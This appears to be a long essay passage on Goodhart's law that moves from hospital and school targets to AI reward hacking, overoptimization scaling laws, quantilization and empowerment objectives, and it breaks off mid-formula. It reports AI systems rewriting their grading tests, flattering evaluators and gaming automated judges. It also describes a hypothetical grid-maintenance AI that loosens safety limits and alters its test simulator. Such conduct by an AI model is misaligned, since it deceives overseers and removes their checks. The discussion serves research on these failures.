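*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examines whether the emergency target helped patients. In 2011–12 hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency patients within four hours. A hospital that missed this target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice its average payment for treating one.

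The economists had records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, but no data from before the target and no English hospitals without it to compare with. They instead studied how long patients stayed. Departures spike just before four hours, because staff hurried people out to meet the limit. The economists used stays below three hours and above about six and a half to estimate how many patients would have left at each point without the limit. They used the same method to estimate what treatment and deaths would have been without it.

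According to these estimates, patients affected by the target spent 21 minutes less in the department, a reduction of 8 per cent. Those whom staff moved from just after the limit to before it spent an average of 59 minutes less. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days were 14 per cent lower than they would have been without the target. After a year the difference was 3 per cent. In *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three economists worked, puts the one-year death rate at 8.7 per cent with the target and 9 per cent without it, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

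Doctors also distorted their decisions to meet the limit by ordering more tests and admitting some patients who then received little treatment on the ward, apparently just to end their recorded wait. Government payments to hospitals for inpatient care rose by about 5 per cent. Patients who could have gone home but spent the night on a ward also lost some freedom. But the Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that the limit cost £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of healthy life gained, about what the health service usually accepts for a new treatment.

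Shorter waits, rather than additional admissions, seem to have saved the lives. The target raised admission rates about equally for patients with more and less serious conditions but shortened their waits by different amounts, and deaths fell most among the patients whose waits fell most. When wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer additional patients, yet deaths fell by a similar amount. In their summary for VoxEU, the economists call this strong but not causal evidence. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a later study with consistent results. It covered more than 5 million patients in England and linked waits of six to eight hours for admission to one additional death for every 82 patients.

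The main result depends on the patients whom staff hurried being similar to others who would have waited as long. If doctors mostly hurried people who were likely to survive anyway, the target would look better than it was. Gruber and colleagues checked for this using characteristics that the target can't change, such as age, and found little sign of it. They estimated only the target's immediate effect, so harm elsewhere, such as a cancelled operation, might not appear in their figures.

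False records are unlikely to explain the result. The economists used the last digits of the recorded times to estimate that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of them. That test would not detect patients kept outside in ambulances, because the clock starts when a patient enters the department. But the deaths came from the national register, so altering the recorded times could not have lowered the death rate.

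### Does more pressure do more harm?

The Texas results don't fit well with Campbell's law, which implies that gaming gets worse as more depends on an indicator. Low-scoring pupils gained under the threat of dismissal or closure but lost under the milder threat of losing a $5,000 bonus. Deming and colleagues also grouped the schools at risk of the lowest rating by how high the risk was, and found no meaningful difference in the effects.

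The options open to staff explain more. Among schools close to a Recognized rating, those where fewer pupils had failed an eighth-grade exam made more use of special education and caused more long-run harm, because a school with only a few weak pupils could exempt a larger share of them. Deming and colleagues conclude that schools took "the path of least resistance". For the English emergency departments, one of the easiest ways to meet the target was to see patients sooner, which was good for them, while the eye clinic could most easily meet its target by cancelling appointments that nobody counted.

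Pressure still matters because it gives people a reason to game. Bevan and Hood expect the amount of gaming to depend on both motive and opportunity. They distinguish staff who report their own failures, staff who try honestly, staff who game when they have reason to, and a few who reject the organization's goals altogether. They fear that honest staff will start to game once they see others rewarded for it. But some people resist even large incentives, as the Corpus Christi caseworkers did with one worth a fifth of their budget.

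None of these studies varied the strength of an incentive at random. The Texas schools under the two kinds of pressure also differed in size and poverty, so the comparison can't show that strength never matters. But it is evidence against a general rule that indicators become less reliable in proportion to the pressure on them. Low-scoring pupils earned more, and emergency patients lived longer, because officials put strong pressure on imperfect indicators. The job-training measures failed because they had little connection with long-run gains from the start.

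If harm depends mainly on the available responses, an agency can reduce it by closing off the bad ones. Many states, including Texas, later limited special-education exemptions. But *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, a chapter in a book on the American job-training programme, warns that staff discover a measure's weaknesses through daily experience, so officials should expect to keep revising their rules.

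## What stronger AI optimizers do to the true goal

Researchers can make an AI system search ten times as hard for a measure's weaknesses, an experiment nobody can run on school or hospital staff. They optimize the system for one score, the proxy reward, and judge the results by a second, the true reward, which they treat as the goal. They can then strengthen the optimization step by step and check whether the true reward keeps rising.

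### How hard an optimizer selects

The simplest optimizer is best-of-n. An AI system writes n answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. A larger n makes the selection stronger, but if the scores are normally distributed, the top score rises only slowly as n grows.

Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (K), also works for optimizers that don't choose from a list. It measures how far a system's behaviour has moved from where it started. K is the natural logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the system now gives. A system that picks at random from the best tenth of its answers makes each of those answers ten times as likely as before, so K is ln 10, or about 2.3.

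For best-of-n, let u be the share of ordinary answers that score lower than a given answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Among winning answers, ln u averages −1/n. Therefore

K = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats this formula as an upper bound because K can be lower when a system has few possible answers. If a system gives each of two answers half the time, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so K never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7.

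K also limits how much selection can improve answers. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if the quality of answers is normally distributed, no optimizer can raise average quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations.

| Number of options, n | Average top score, in standard deviations | K | Highest average that K allows |
|---|---|---|---|
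| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 12.8 | 5.1 |

Best-of-n comes close to the limit in each case.

### How much an optimizer can change

An optimizer's reach is how much of the world it can change. Best-of-n has little reach because it only returns answers the system might have given anyway. A system that can run programs or rewrite benefit rules has much more, even if it compares fewer options.

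The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers many cases in which AI systems raised a proxy reward without doing what their designers wanted. A system that only writes answers can raise its reward by flattering the reader or writing longer answers. A programming agent can also rewrite the tests that grade its work. It needs access to the tests to do this, but it doesn't necessarily have to search harder.

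K is a poor measure of reach. Wahi argues that distance alone can't show how vulnerable a system is, because a small change may exploit an error close to the system's ordinary behaviour, while a large change may lead to behaviour that the score measures accurately. In one of Wahi's cases, a revised instruction used an automated judge's preferred vocabulary and raised a system's pass rate from 23.1 to 80 per cent, although the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

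Small changes can also add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated diabetes patient whose AI controller gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step. Each dose looks almost ordinary, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares controllers by how often they bring the patient into each condition, as well as by the doses they give.

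### Language models trained on imperfect scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of stronger optimization on language models that are now old. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters. It compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores.

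The proxy reward kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the true reward followed the curve

a√K − bK,

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at √K = a/2b and returns to its starting level at √K = a/b, which is four times the K of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

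They also used reinforcement learning, which gradually changes the language model itself. The true reward again rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve, but reinforcement learning needed a much larger K than best-of-n to get similar results. K can therefore measure how strongly one method is optimizing, but it isn't a fair way to compare two methods.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because the true reward would have kept rising with normally distributed errors. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers tend to be better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length after answers become too long. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which delayed the fall.

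These results support the claim that strong optimization can undo the gains of mild optimization, but they don't show that a more capable system does more damage. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true reward peaked at almost the same K and the gap between the two rewards was about the same. However, they tried only these two sizes and thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate its evaluator deliberately. Wang and colleagues describe newer models that exploit their evaluators' biases.

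*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. The study measured the true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the system's answer to a human one.

Aouad and colleagues asked how the gains depend on the amount of data behind the proxy reward. Write D for the number of comparisons. Their theory and experiments suggest that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

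√min(K, ln D).

The logarithm appears because D comparisons involve at most 2D answers, and the best of 2D normal draws lies only about √(2 ln 2D) standard deviations above the mean. In the model, the answers' qualities are independent, so the comparisons give no information about the remaining answers, and searching harder among those adds nothing.

To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, √(ln D) and ln D fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.2 and 99.0 per cent of the variation in the peak true reward. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies when the comparisons contained no errors. Across all settings, it explained about 95 to 99 per cent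 of the variation, though each fit used only ten trained proxies.

If the law is right, the benefit of more data grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln D) by about 40 per cent. Doubling √(ln D) from there would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

However, limited data doesn't always make strong optimization harmful. In one of their proofs, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Answers that nobody has compared then get an average score, much as shrinkage pulls uncertain scores towards the mean. Stronger optimization eventually stops raising the expected true reward, but never lowers it. The fall that Gao and colleagues saw probably happened because their reward models gave high scores to unfamiliar answers instead of adjusting for uncertainty.

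### Four shapes, and a fifth

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways the true reward can behave under best-of-n and similar methods, and rising then falling is only one of them.

| As selection gets stronger, the true reward | This happens, for example, if |
|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Higher-scoring answers are better all the way up |
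| Rises, then falls | Quality rises with the score at first, but the very top answers are poor |
| Falls, then rises | Most high-scoring answers are poor, but the very top ones are excellent |
| Falls from the start | Higher-scoring answers are worse all the way up |

In the second case, they call the point where the true reward peaks the hacking threshold. Suppose that an answer which outscores a share u of the others is worth u − u¹⁰. Its worth then rises up to about the 77th percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The average worth of the best of n answers is

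n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10).

The true reward is 0.41 for a single random answer and peaks at 0.52 with three answers, so the threshold in this example is three. It falls back to 0.41 with 10 answers and to 0.08 with 100. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for finding the threshold requires a sample of answers whose true reward is already known.

They call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows steady improvement. In Wahi's example, the proxy reward is always the true reward plus the same constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so harder selection always helps.

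With best-of-n, the true reward can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose answers are ranked by score, and the bottom half are worth 0, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are worth 1, the next 0.99 per cent are worth 0 and the top 0.01 per cent are worth 1. The average worth is then 0.49 for a random answer, 0.93 for the best of six, 0.06 for the best of 500 and almost 1 for the best of 100,000. Khalaf and colleagues state that the true reward has at most one turning point, provided it is bounded and never negative, but this example meets both conditions. Their theorem needs an extra one, such as that quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

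It matters how good the highest-scoring options are. When the measure is child survival, they are probably good, but when it is an employment rate, they may be the harshest programmes.

### Simulated traffic, epidemics and insulin

Language models that answer questions have little direct effect on the world. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested agents that act step by step in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and a diabetes patient, and in a video game. They paired each of nine proxy rewards with a true reward. They made the agents more capable mainly by using larger models, but in some of the simulations they also tried longer training, finer control and better observations.

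In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those, all in the traffic and epidemic simulations, the true reward dropped abruptly once the model passed a certain size. The proxy and true rewards usually stayed positively correlated, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem.

In one traffic simulation, a self-driving car had to join a busy road. The proxy reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true reward depended on journey times. Smaller models let the car merge, which briefly slowed the others. Larger models stopped it on the slip road, which let most drivers go faster but left its passengers stuck. A national average could rise in the same way if a policy slightly helped most people and left a few with no options.

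In the epidemic simulation, it is less clear that larger models left the population worse off or less free. The proxy reward counted infections and the severity of social-distancing rules. Larger models introduced strict rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. The true reward fell because it also included a political penalty, on the assumption that people resent strict rules when few are visibly ill.

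The diabetes simulation showed no abrupt change. The agent's proxy reward was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including emergency hospital visits. Larger models reduced the health risk but used more insulin. A patient who pays for her own insulin might have to give up other things to buy it, even though the health indicator improved as intended.

In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane flying while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. More capable agents survived longer and so also scored more points.

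Laidlaw and colleagues used versions of the same diabetes and epidemic simulations. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, which is an ordinary way of acting. They define reward hacking as occurring when an agent optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition.

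| True reward (higher is better) | Diabetes, in thousands | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| Optimized for the proxy alone | −599.0 | −29.6 |
| Optimized for the proxy, with the best penalty for departing from the base policy | −47.6 | −10.2 |
| Optimized for the true reward | −43.4 | −2.7 |

In both simulations, optimizing the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy. With a penalty for departing from the base policy, the diabetes agent achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, but the epidemic agent achieved only about 21 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how well a penalty would work in practice, because the researchers tried several and reported the one with the highest true reward. A health ministry that uses a proxy because it can't measure the true reward could not choose a penalty this way.

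Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much improvement a correlation can guarantee. If both gains are in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ.

Here χ² also measures distance from the base policy. It is the average ratio of new to old probability, taken over the new behaviour, minus one. It grows much faster than K. For best-of-n it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about 4 for the best of ten and about 500 for the best of a thousand.

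With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.37 standard deviations for the best of ten. The guarantee disappears when n exceeds 21. The actual gain may be much larger. If the errors are also normal, it is about 1.2 standard deviations for the best of ten and keeps growing as n increases. But someone who knows only the correlation can be sure of a gain only when selection is fairly mild.

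### Perfect optimizers and fixed objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more alarming result about an optimizer at the limit of capability. In the paper's model, a designer gives an agent an objective that ranks outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy that best serves the objective.

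Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. One acts without knowing anything about the world or what people want, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies there. The other knows the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary objective, and may rearrange everything to achieve it. They consider situations in which the ignorant agent leaves things roughly as they are and the competent one destroys nearly everything of value. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between those two outcomes.

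To stay above that threshold, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want:

bits needed ≥ (1/q) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))].

The threshold is v, and w is close to the value that an agent with an arbitrary objective would produce. The attainability, q, is the highest chance a perfectly informed agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify good ones in a huge range of circumstances.

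For example, if v is 0.5, w is 0.001 and q is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues would fall far short. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger.

The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is hard to accept for health or education. Someone who knows that it is good for the children of one village to survive can infer that the same is true in the next village. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally valuable outcomes, but then q is the chance of reaching some outcome in the group. If a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them, q would be close to one, and the requirement in the example would fall from 4 million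 bits to about 4 bits. They argue that q would stay tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. This may not hold for literacy, since some ways of teaching a country to read could work where others fail.

The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of which outcomes are attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, notes that people need oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it, which fits poorly with this assumption.

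Designers also have sources of information besides comparisons. A language model learns a great deal about what people value from ordinary text before anyone collects ratings. This information also counts in the theorem if it becomes part of the objective.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is a perfect optimizer, and that the designer fixes its objective before it learns about the world and never corrects it. Marklund and colleagues agree that continuing feedback should do better. The theorem doesn't give the level of capability at which danger begins, and they leave open whether it applies to a system that has finished training and no longer explicitly optimizes an objective.

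The safety of random behaviour is also an assumption here. It is plausible for a robot that can barely stand, but it would be false for a controller already connected to a patient's insulin pump, where random doses could kill her.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting optimization can help, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". They limit it by penalizing K, the divergence from the best policies available without any information. If some of those policies are better than others in the real world, then some objective and some penalty strength give a better average result than those policies, however little information the designer can supply. The proof doesn't identify the right objective or penalty strength, and the improvement could be very small.

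The word "catastrophic" also has a broader meaning in the theorem than in ordinary use. The threshold can lie anywhere up to the value the ignorant agent achieves, so a result slightly worse than doing nothing useful could count as catastrophic. The later paper measures how much of the existing benefit an agent destroys. If life without the agent is worth 100 and a world unrelated to human preferences is worth 0, an agent that breaks a vase might leave 99.9, while one that leaves 10 has destroyed 90 per cent of the benefit.

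The theorem is therefore a warning about perfect optimizers with fixed, poorly informed objectives. If a ministry told an AI system to maximize employment and people had no way to correct it later, the system would meet some of these conditions. But the theorem isn't evidence that such a system would cause a catastrophe at any particular level of capability, including today's.

### Whose true reward?

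In the language-model experiments, the "true" reward is usually another model's rating. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment does not cover a second gap, between the ratings and what people actually want. In their own language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that strong enough optimization could exploit even the larger reward model that stood in for the true reward.

The simulations avoid this problem, but researchers have chosen different true goals for them. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin and a true reward for health. An agent that spent more on insulin to keep the patient well could therefore count as a failure in the first study and a success in the second. The simulator can calculate both scores exactly, but those calculations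 don't show which score matters.

None of these experiments measures human freedom. The epidemic simulation comes closest because its scores include the severity of restrictions, but Pan and colleagues use severity as a proxy for economic harm. A rule that keeps people at home receives the same penalty whether or not anyone wanted to go out.

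## Limiting optimization or measuring freedom directly

In a simulation, researchers can calculate the true reward at every step and see when optimization starts to do harm. A ministry that wants people to be freer cannot calculate their freedom this way. It can limit how hard anyone optimizes its indicators or try to measure freedom better. Each kind of failure has a remedy, but none of the remedies prevents all the harm.

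| Failure | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Shrinkage and more years of data | The lasting gap between functioning and freedom |
| Extremal | A limit on how far anyone pushes the indicator | Harm at ordinary values |
| Causal | A trial that measures the goal as well as the indicator | Effects that the trial doesn't count |
| Adversarial | Closing off the easiest ways to cheat | Ways that staff discover later |

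The remedies can also conflict. For example, closing off ways to cheat means changing the rules often, but shrinkage works best with several years of comparable data.

### Choosing at random from the better options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting optimization with a method called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks ordinary actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The ordinary actions might be the ones a human official would consider, weighted by how likely the official is to choose each.

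Suppose an official would choose action a with probability p(a), and that it does some hidden harm c(a), which is never negative. The quantilizer chooses a with probability at most p(a)/q, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, so when q is 10 per cent, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the official's.

Suppose a ministry has 1,000 candidate employment policies, and an ordinary official is equally likely to choose any of them. One policy, which abolishes every benefit, has the highest predicted employment rate and does 1,000 units of harm, while the others do none. A maximizer is certain to pick it. A quantilizer with q at 10 per cent picks at random from the 100 policies with the highest predicted employment rates, so it has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the harmful one. Its expected harm is 10 units,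 compared with 1 unit for the official.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably fine, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

Quantilization doesn't help when most of the top options are bad for the same reason. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 policies cut the benefits of people who refuse jobs, and these policies have the 100 highest predicted employment rates. The quantilizer will certainly choose one of them, whereas the official would do so one time in ten. Taylor's guarantee still holds, because the expected harm is exactly ten times the official's. But the ministry has mistaken a rise in employment for a rise in freedom, and choosing at random among the top-ranked policies doesn't correct that mistake.

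The essay *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect little hidden harm from ordinary actions. People who design a score may forget some possible failures, but they probably won't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption fits employment policy poorly, because benefit cuts are common and the employment rate doesn't measure the freedom people lose through these cuts.

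The best value of q depends on how much hidden harm ordinary policies cause. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and are accurate apart from the hidden harm. If ordinary policies cause hidden harm averaging 0.05 standard deviations, the guarantees are as follows.

| Share of policies kept, q | Average score | Highest possible expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
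| 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

Here the ministry should keep about a tenth of the policies. If the average hidden harm were ten times as large, no value of q would guarantee a positive result. To choose q well, the ministry would need to know how much its ordinary policies already reduce people's freedom, which its indicator doesn't measure. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty in general terms, and also asks where a trustworthy set of ordinary actions would come from. If a capable AI system drew up the 1,000 policies, the ministry would have no reason to think they were as harmless as policies drawn up by an official.

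MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a family loses its home only if the ministry cuts its benefits six months running. If a tenth of ordinary policies cut benefits, and officials pick one at random each month, the family has a one in a million chance of losing its home. But if those policies are also the top-scoring tenth, a quantilizer that picks from that tenth each month is certain to cut benefits all six times. The ministry could restore the tenfold limit by ranking whole six-month plans, but it would then have to foresee six months of consequences.

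If the only problem is ordinary noise, the ministry would give up almost half of the possible gain by being cautious. The best of 1,000 policies scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.75 for a random pick from the top tenth. *When to use quantilization* also argues that maximizing the score may give a better guarantee if hidden harm can't exceed some modest limit.

### Enough for everyone instead of the highest average

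Nussbaum's theory of justice suggests a different limit. She argues that a society should bring every citizen up to an adequate level of each central capability. An official who follows her has no reason to keep raising an average once everyone has enough, and can't offset one person's loss with small gains to many others. The simulated car that raised average speed by stranding its own passengers would violate this limit.

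The threshold has to apply to what people can do. If the ministry instead requires every adult to have a job, it has set a target of 100 per cent employment, which would take coercion to meet. A target for the national rate, such as 75 per cent, is less dangerous because officials can stop when they reach it, but they could still meet it by cutting benefits.

Thresholds create an incentive to focus on people just below them. Suppose an adequate level is 10 points, four people have 9, 9, 8 and 2, and the ministry can hand out four points. If it counts how many people have enough, it will lift the first three to 10 and leave the fourth at 2. If it adds up everyone's shortfall, it has no reason to prefer anyone, since each point reduces the total by one. If it squares each shortfall before adding, it will give all four points to the person at 2, because that lowers the total by 48, while lifting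 the other three would lower it by only 6. Squaring helps the worst-off person most, but it leaves all four people below 10.

A reader's comment on *when to use quantilization* applies thresholds to teachers whose pay depends on test scores. If every teacher above a pass mark gets the same pay, good teachers who care about their pupils can stop teaching to the test, because they expect to pass anyway. Weak teachers still have a reason to teach to the test. The essay's author replied that all the teachers might still exploit the test as far as they could. In Texas, schools close to a rating threshold seemed to exploit the rules by moving weak pupils into special education.

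An AI system may also overshoot a threshold. If it maximizes the probability that employment reaches 75 per cent, it has a reason to aim for 85 in case something goes wrong. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes that a system instead aim for set average results on several criteria. A system that aims for an average of exactly 75 per cent gains nothing by overshooting. However, an even chance of 60 or 90 per cent would meet the same target, so the ministry would also have to limit the spread of possible results.

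### Indicators kept out of the objective

A ministry that optimizes employment can watch figures it doesn't reward, such as later wages, evictions, or the number of people who leave benefits without a job. According to Wahi, the clearest warning sign is that the optimized score keeps rising while an independent measure of the task gets worse. The independent measure may also stay flat, or be poor from the start if the first gains came from a shortcut. Wahi adds that researchers should state what their independent measure covers, because it is imperfect too.

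Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several indicators of the same goal. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. If their errors are independent, the average of four has a correlation of about 0.94. But employment, hours worked and the number of people leaving benefits all rise when a government cuts benefits, so they share much of their error. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, even an unlimited number of such indicators would raise the correlation with the goal only to about 0.88.

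A check also loses its value when the optimizer can keep submitting proposals until one passes. Suppose an AI system proposes employment plans, and a check on evictions rejects 90 per cent of harmful plans and no harmless ones. If half the proposals are harmful, about 9 per cent of those that pass will be harmful. If the system searches so hard for high employment that 99 per cent of its proposals are harmful, about 91 per cent of those that pass will be harmful, even though the check is as accurate as before.

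The optimizer must not be able to alter the check either. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the limits that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

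### Measuring the option to refuse

Employment figures would be a better measure of freedom if the ministry also recorded whether workers could have turned down their jobs. In the hypothetical town, 85 people had jobs both when officials created good ones and when they only closed off the alternatives, but workers could have refused only in the first case. A survey that asked workers what would have happened if they had refused would distinguish the two cases.

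Some answers would be wrong because workers would underestimate the help available, and others might never have considered refusing. The ministry could supplement the survey with facts about the rules, such as how much a person receives after turning down a job and how long the payment takes to arrive. It could also follow people who did refuse and record whether they kept their homes. This would be difficult where the consequences of refusing are so severe that almost nobody does it, but the lack of refusals would then be a reason to investigate further.

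Once officials have a target for this figure, they could manipulate it too. They might offer a generous payment to people who refuse work, then require a 40-page form to claim it. A ministry that focused only on whether people can refuse work could also pay everyone a decent income and stop helping them find jobs. People with no job offers would then be free to live without work but not to take a job. The ministry needs to know both whether people have an acceptable offer and whether they can turn it down.

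### Can anyone find the point where optimization turns harmful?

If a ministry knew when further optimization would start to reduce freedom, it could stop just before that point. Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point in advance for general-purpose AI systems. Designers would need to know how common very large errors are. To know that, they would have to define the goal mathematically, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need an indicator.

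They also think harm is likely, because an indicator leaves many aspects of the goal unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. By the time people noticed the problem, a capable system might resist correction. So they want optimization limited on principle, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

Their argument makes a good case for caution but gives no way to choose the limit. If nobody knows where optimization becomes harmful, nobody can tell whether a limit comes too late or so early that it gives up most of the benefit. Not knowing how common large errors are also doesn't show that they are common. For child survival, there are good reasons to think even the highest scores are real.

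Others use data to decide how far to optimize. Khalaf and colleagues calibrate the strength of selection once, on samples of the true reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead stopped training a language model, Llama 2, when a warning signal indicated that the model was exploiting its reward. The resulting model did much better than one trained without early stopping, and better than one trained with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. GPT-4 judged the answers, so this shows only that the signal worked by GPT-4's standards.

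These positions conflict less than they seem to. Maier, Maier and David say that designers can't find the point where optimization becomes harmful without access to the goal, and Khalaf and colleagues assume some access to it. The practical question is whether a ministry could get samples of people's real freedom.

Such samples would be hard to get because a person's freedom includes options she never took. The best substitute might be a long interview about what she could have done, checked against local jobs, services and benefit rules. The result would still be an estimate, and researchers would have to decide how much weight to give each option.

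The ministry would also need to interview about 1,600 people in each of two groups of programmes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in average freedom between them, even if the interviews were perfectly accurate. The harmful point most likely lies among the rare programmes with extreme scores, which would have too few participants for that.

Calibration also assumes that the future resembles the sample. This is reasonable for a language model that keeps choosing from the same sorts of answers, but less so for a ministry that changes the benefit rules, because the new rules change how employment relates to freedom. The ministry could expand a programme in stages and repeat the interviews at each stage. That works for harm it can notice and undo, such as a badly designed form, but not for a system that has become too powerful to stop.

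Marklund and colleagues suggest ongoing feedback from an AI system's designers for similar reasons. The system could ask the designers about outcomes it is unsure of, and they could correct its objective as they watched it act. Marklund and colleagues think this might reduce the risk without limiting the system's abilities, since limiting them would also reduce the good it can do.

### Rewarding an AI system for what people could do

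Another approach is to give the AI system a better objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes one based on people's ability to achieve many possible goals, and cites the capability approach as inspiration. The system doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants. This avoids one danger of making flourishing the objective, which *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes as treating well-being as a single thing to maximize instead of letting people shape their own lives.

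For each goal g that a person might have, the system estimates her ability to attain it from the present situation s:

C(g, s) = 1 if she has already attained g, and otherwise C(g, s) = γ × (average of C(g, s′)).

Here s′ is the situation one step later, and the average covers everything that might happen if she pursued g. If no further steps are possible and she hasn't attained g, C is zero. The number γ is slightly below one, so C is the probability that she succeeds, reduced for delay. If γ is 0.9 and she is certain to get a college place after three steps, C is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

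Her individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g, s)²,

where the sum covers all her possible goals. Heitzig and Potham measure it in bits. They prefer an exponent of 2, though their conditions allow any exponent above one. Squaring makes a reliable option count for more than several uncertain ones.

Suppose a woman could have two goals, to take a job or to study, and ignore delay.

| Her situation | C for the job | C for study | Sum of squares | Power |
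|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets whichever she chooses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| She gets the job whatever she wants | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Chance decides, whatever she wants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| She would probably get the job if she tried, and has an even chance of a college place if she tried for that | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.08 bits |

An AI system that took away her chance to study would reduce her power from one bit to zero, which would lower the system's score even if she stayed employed.

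The system then combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

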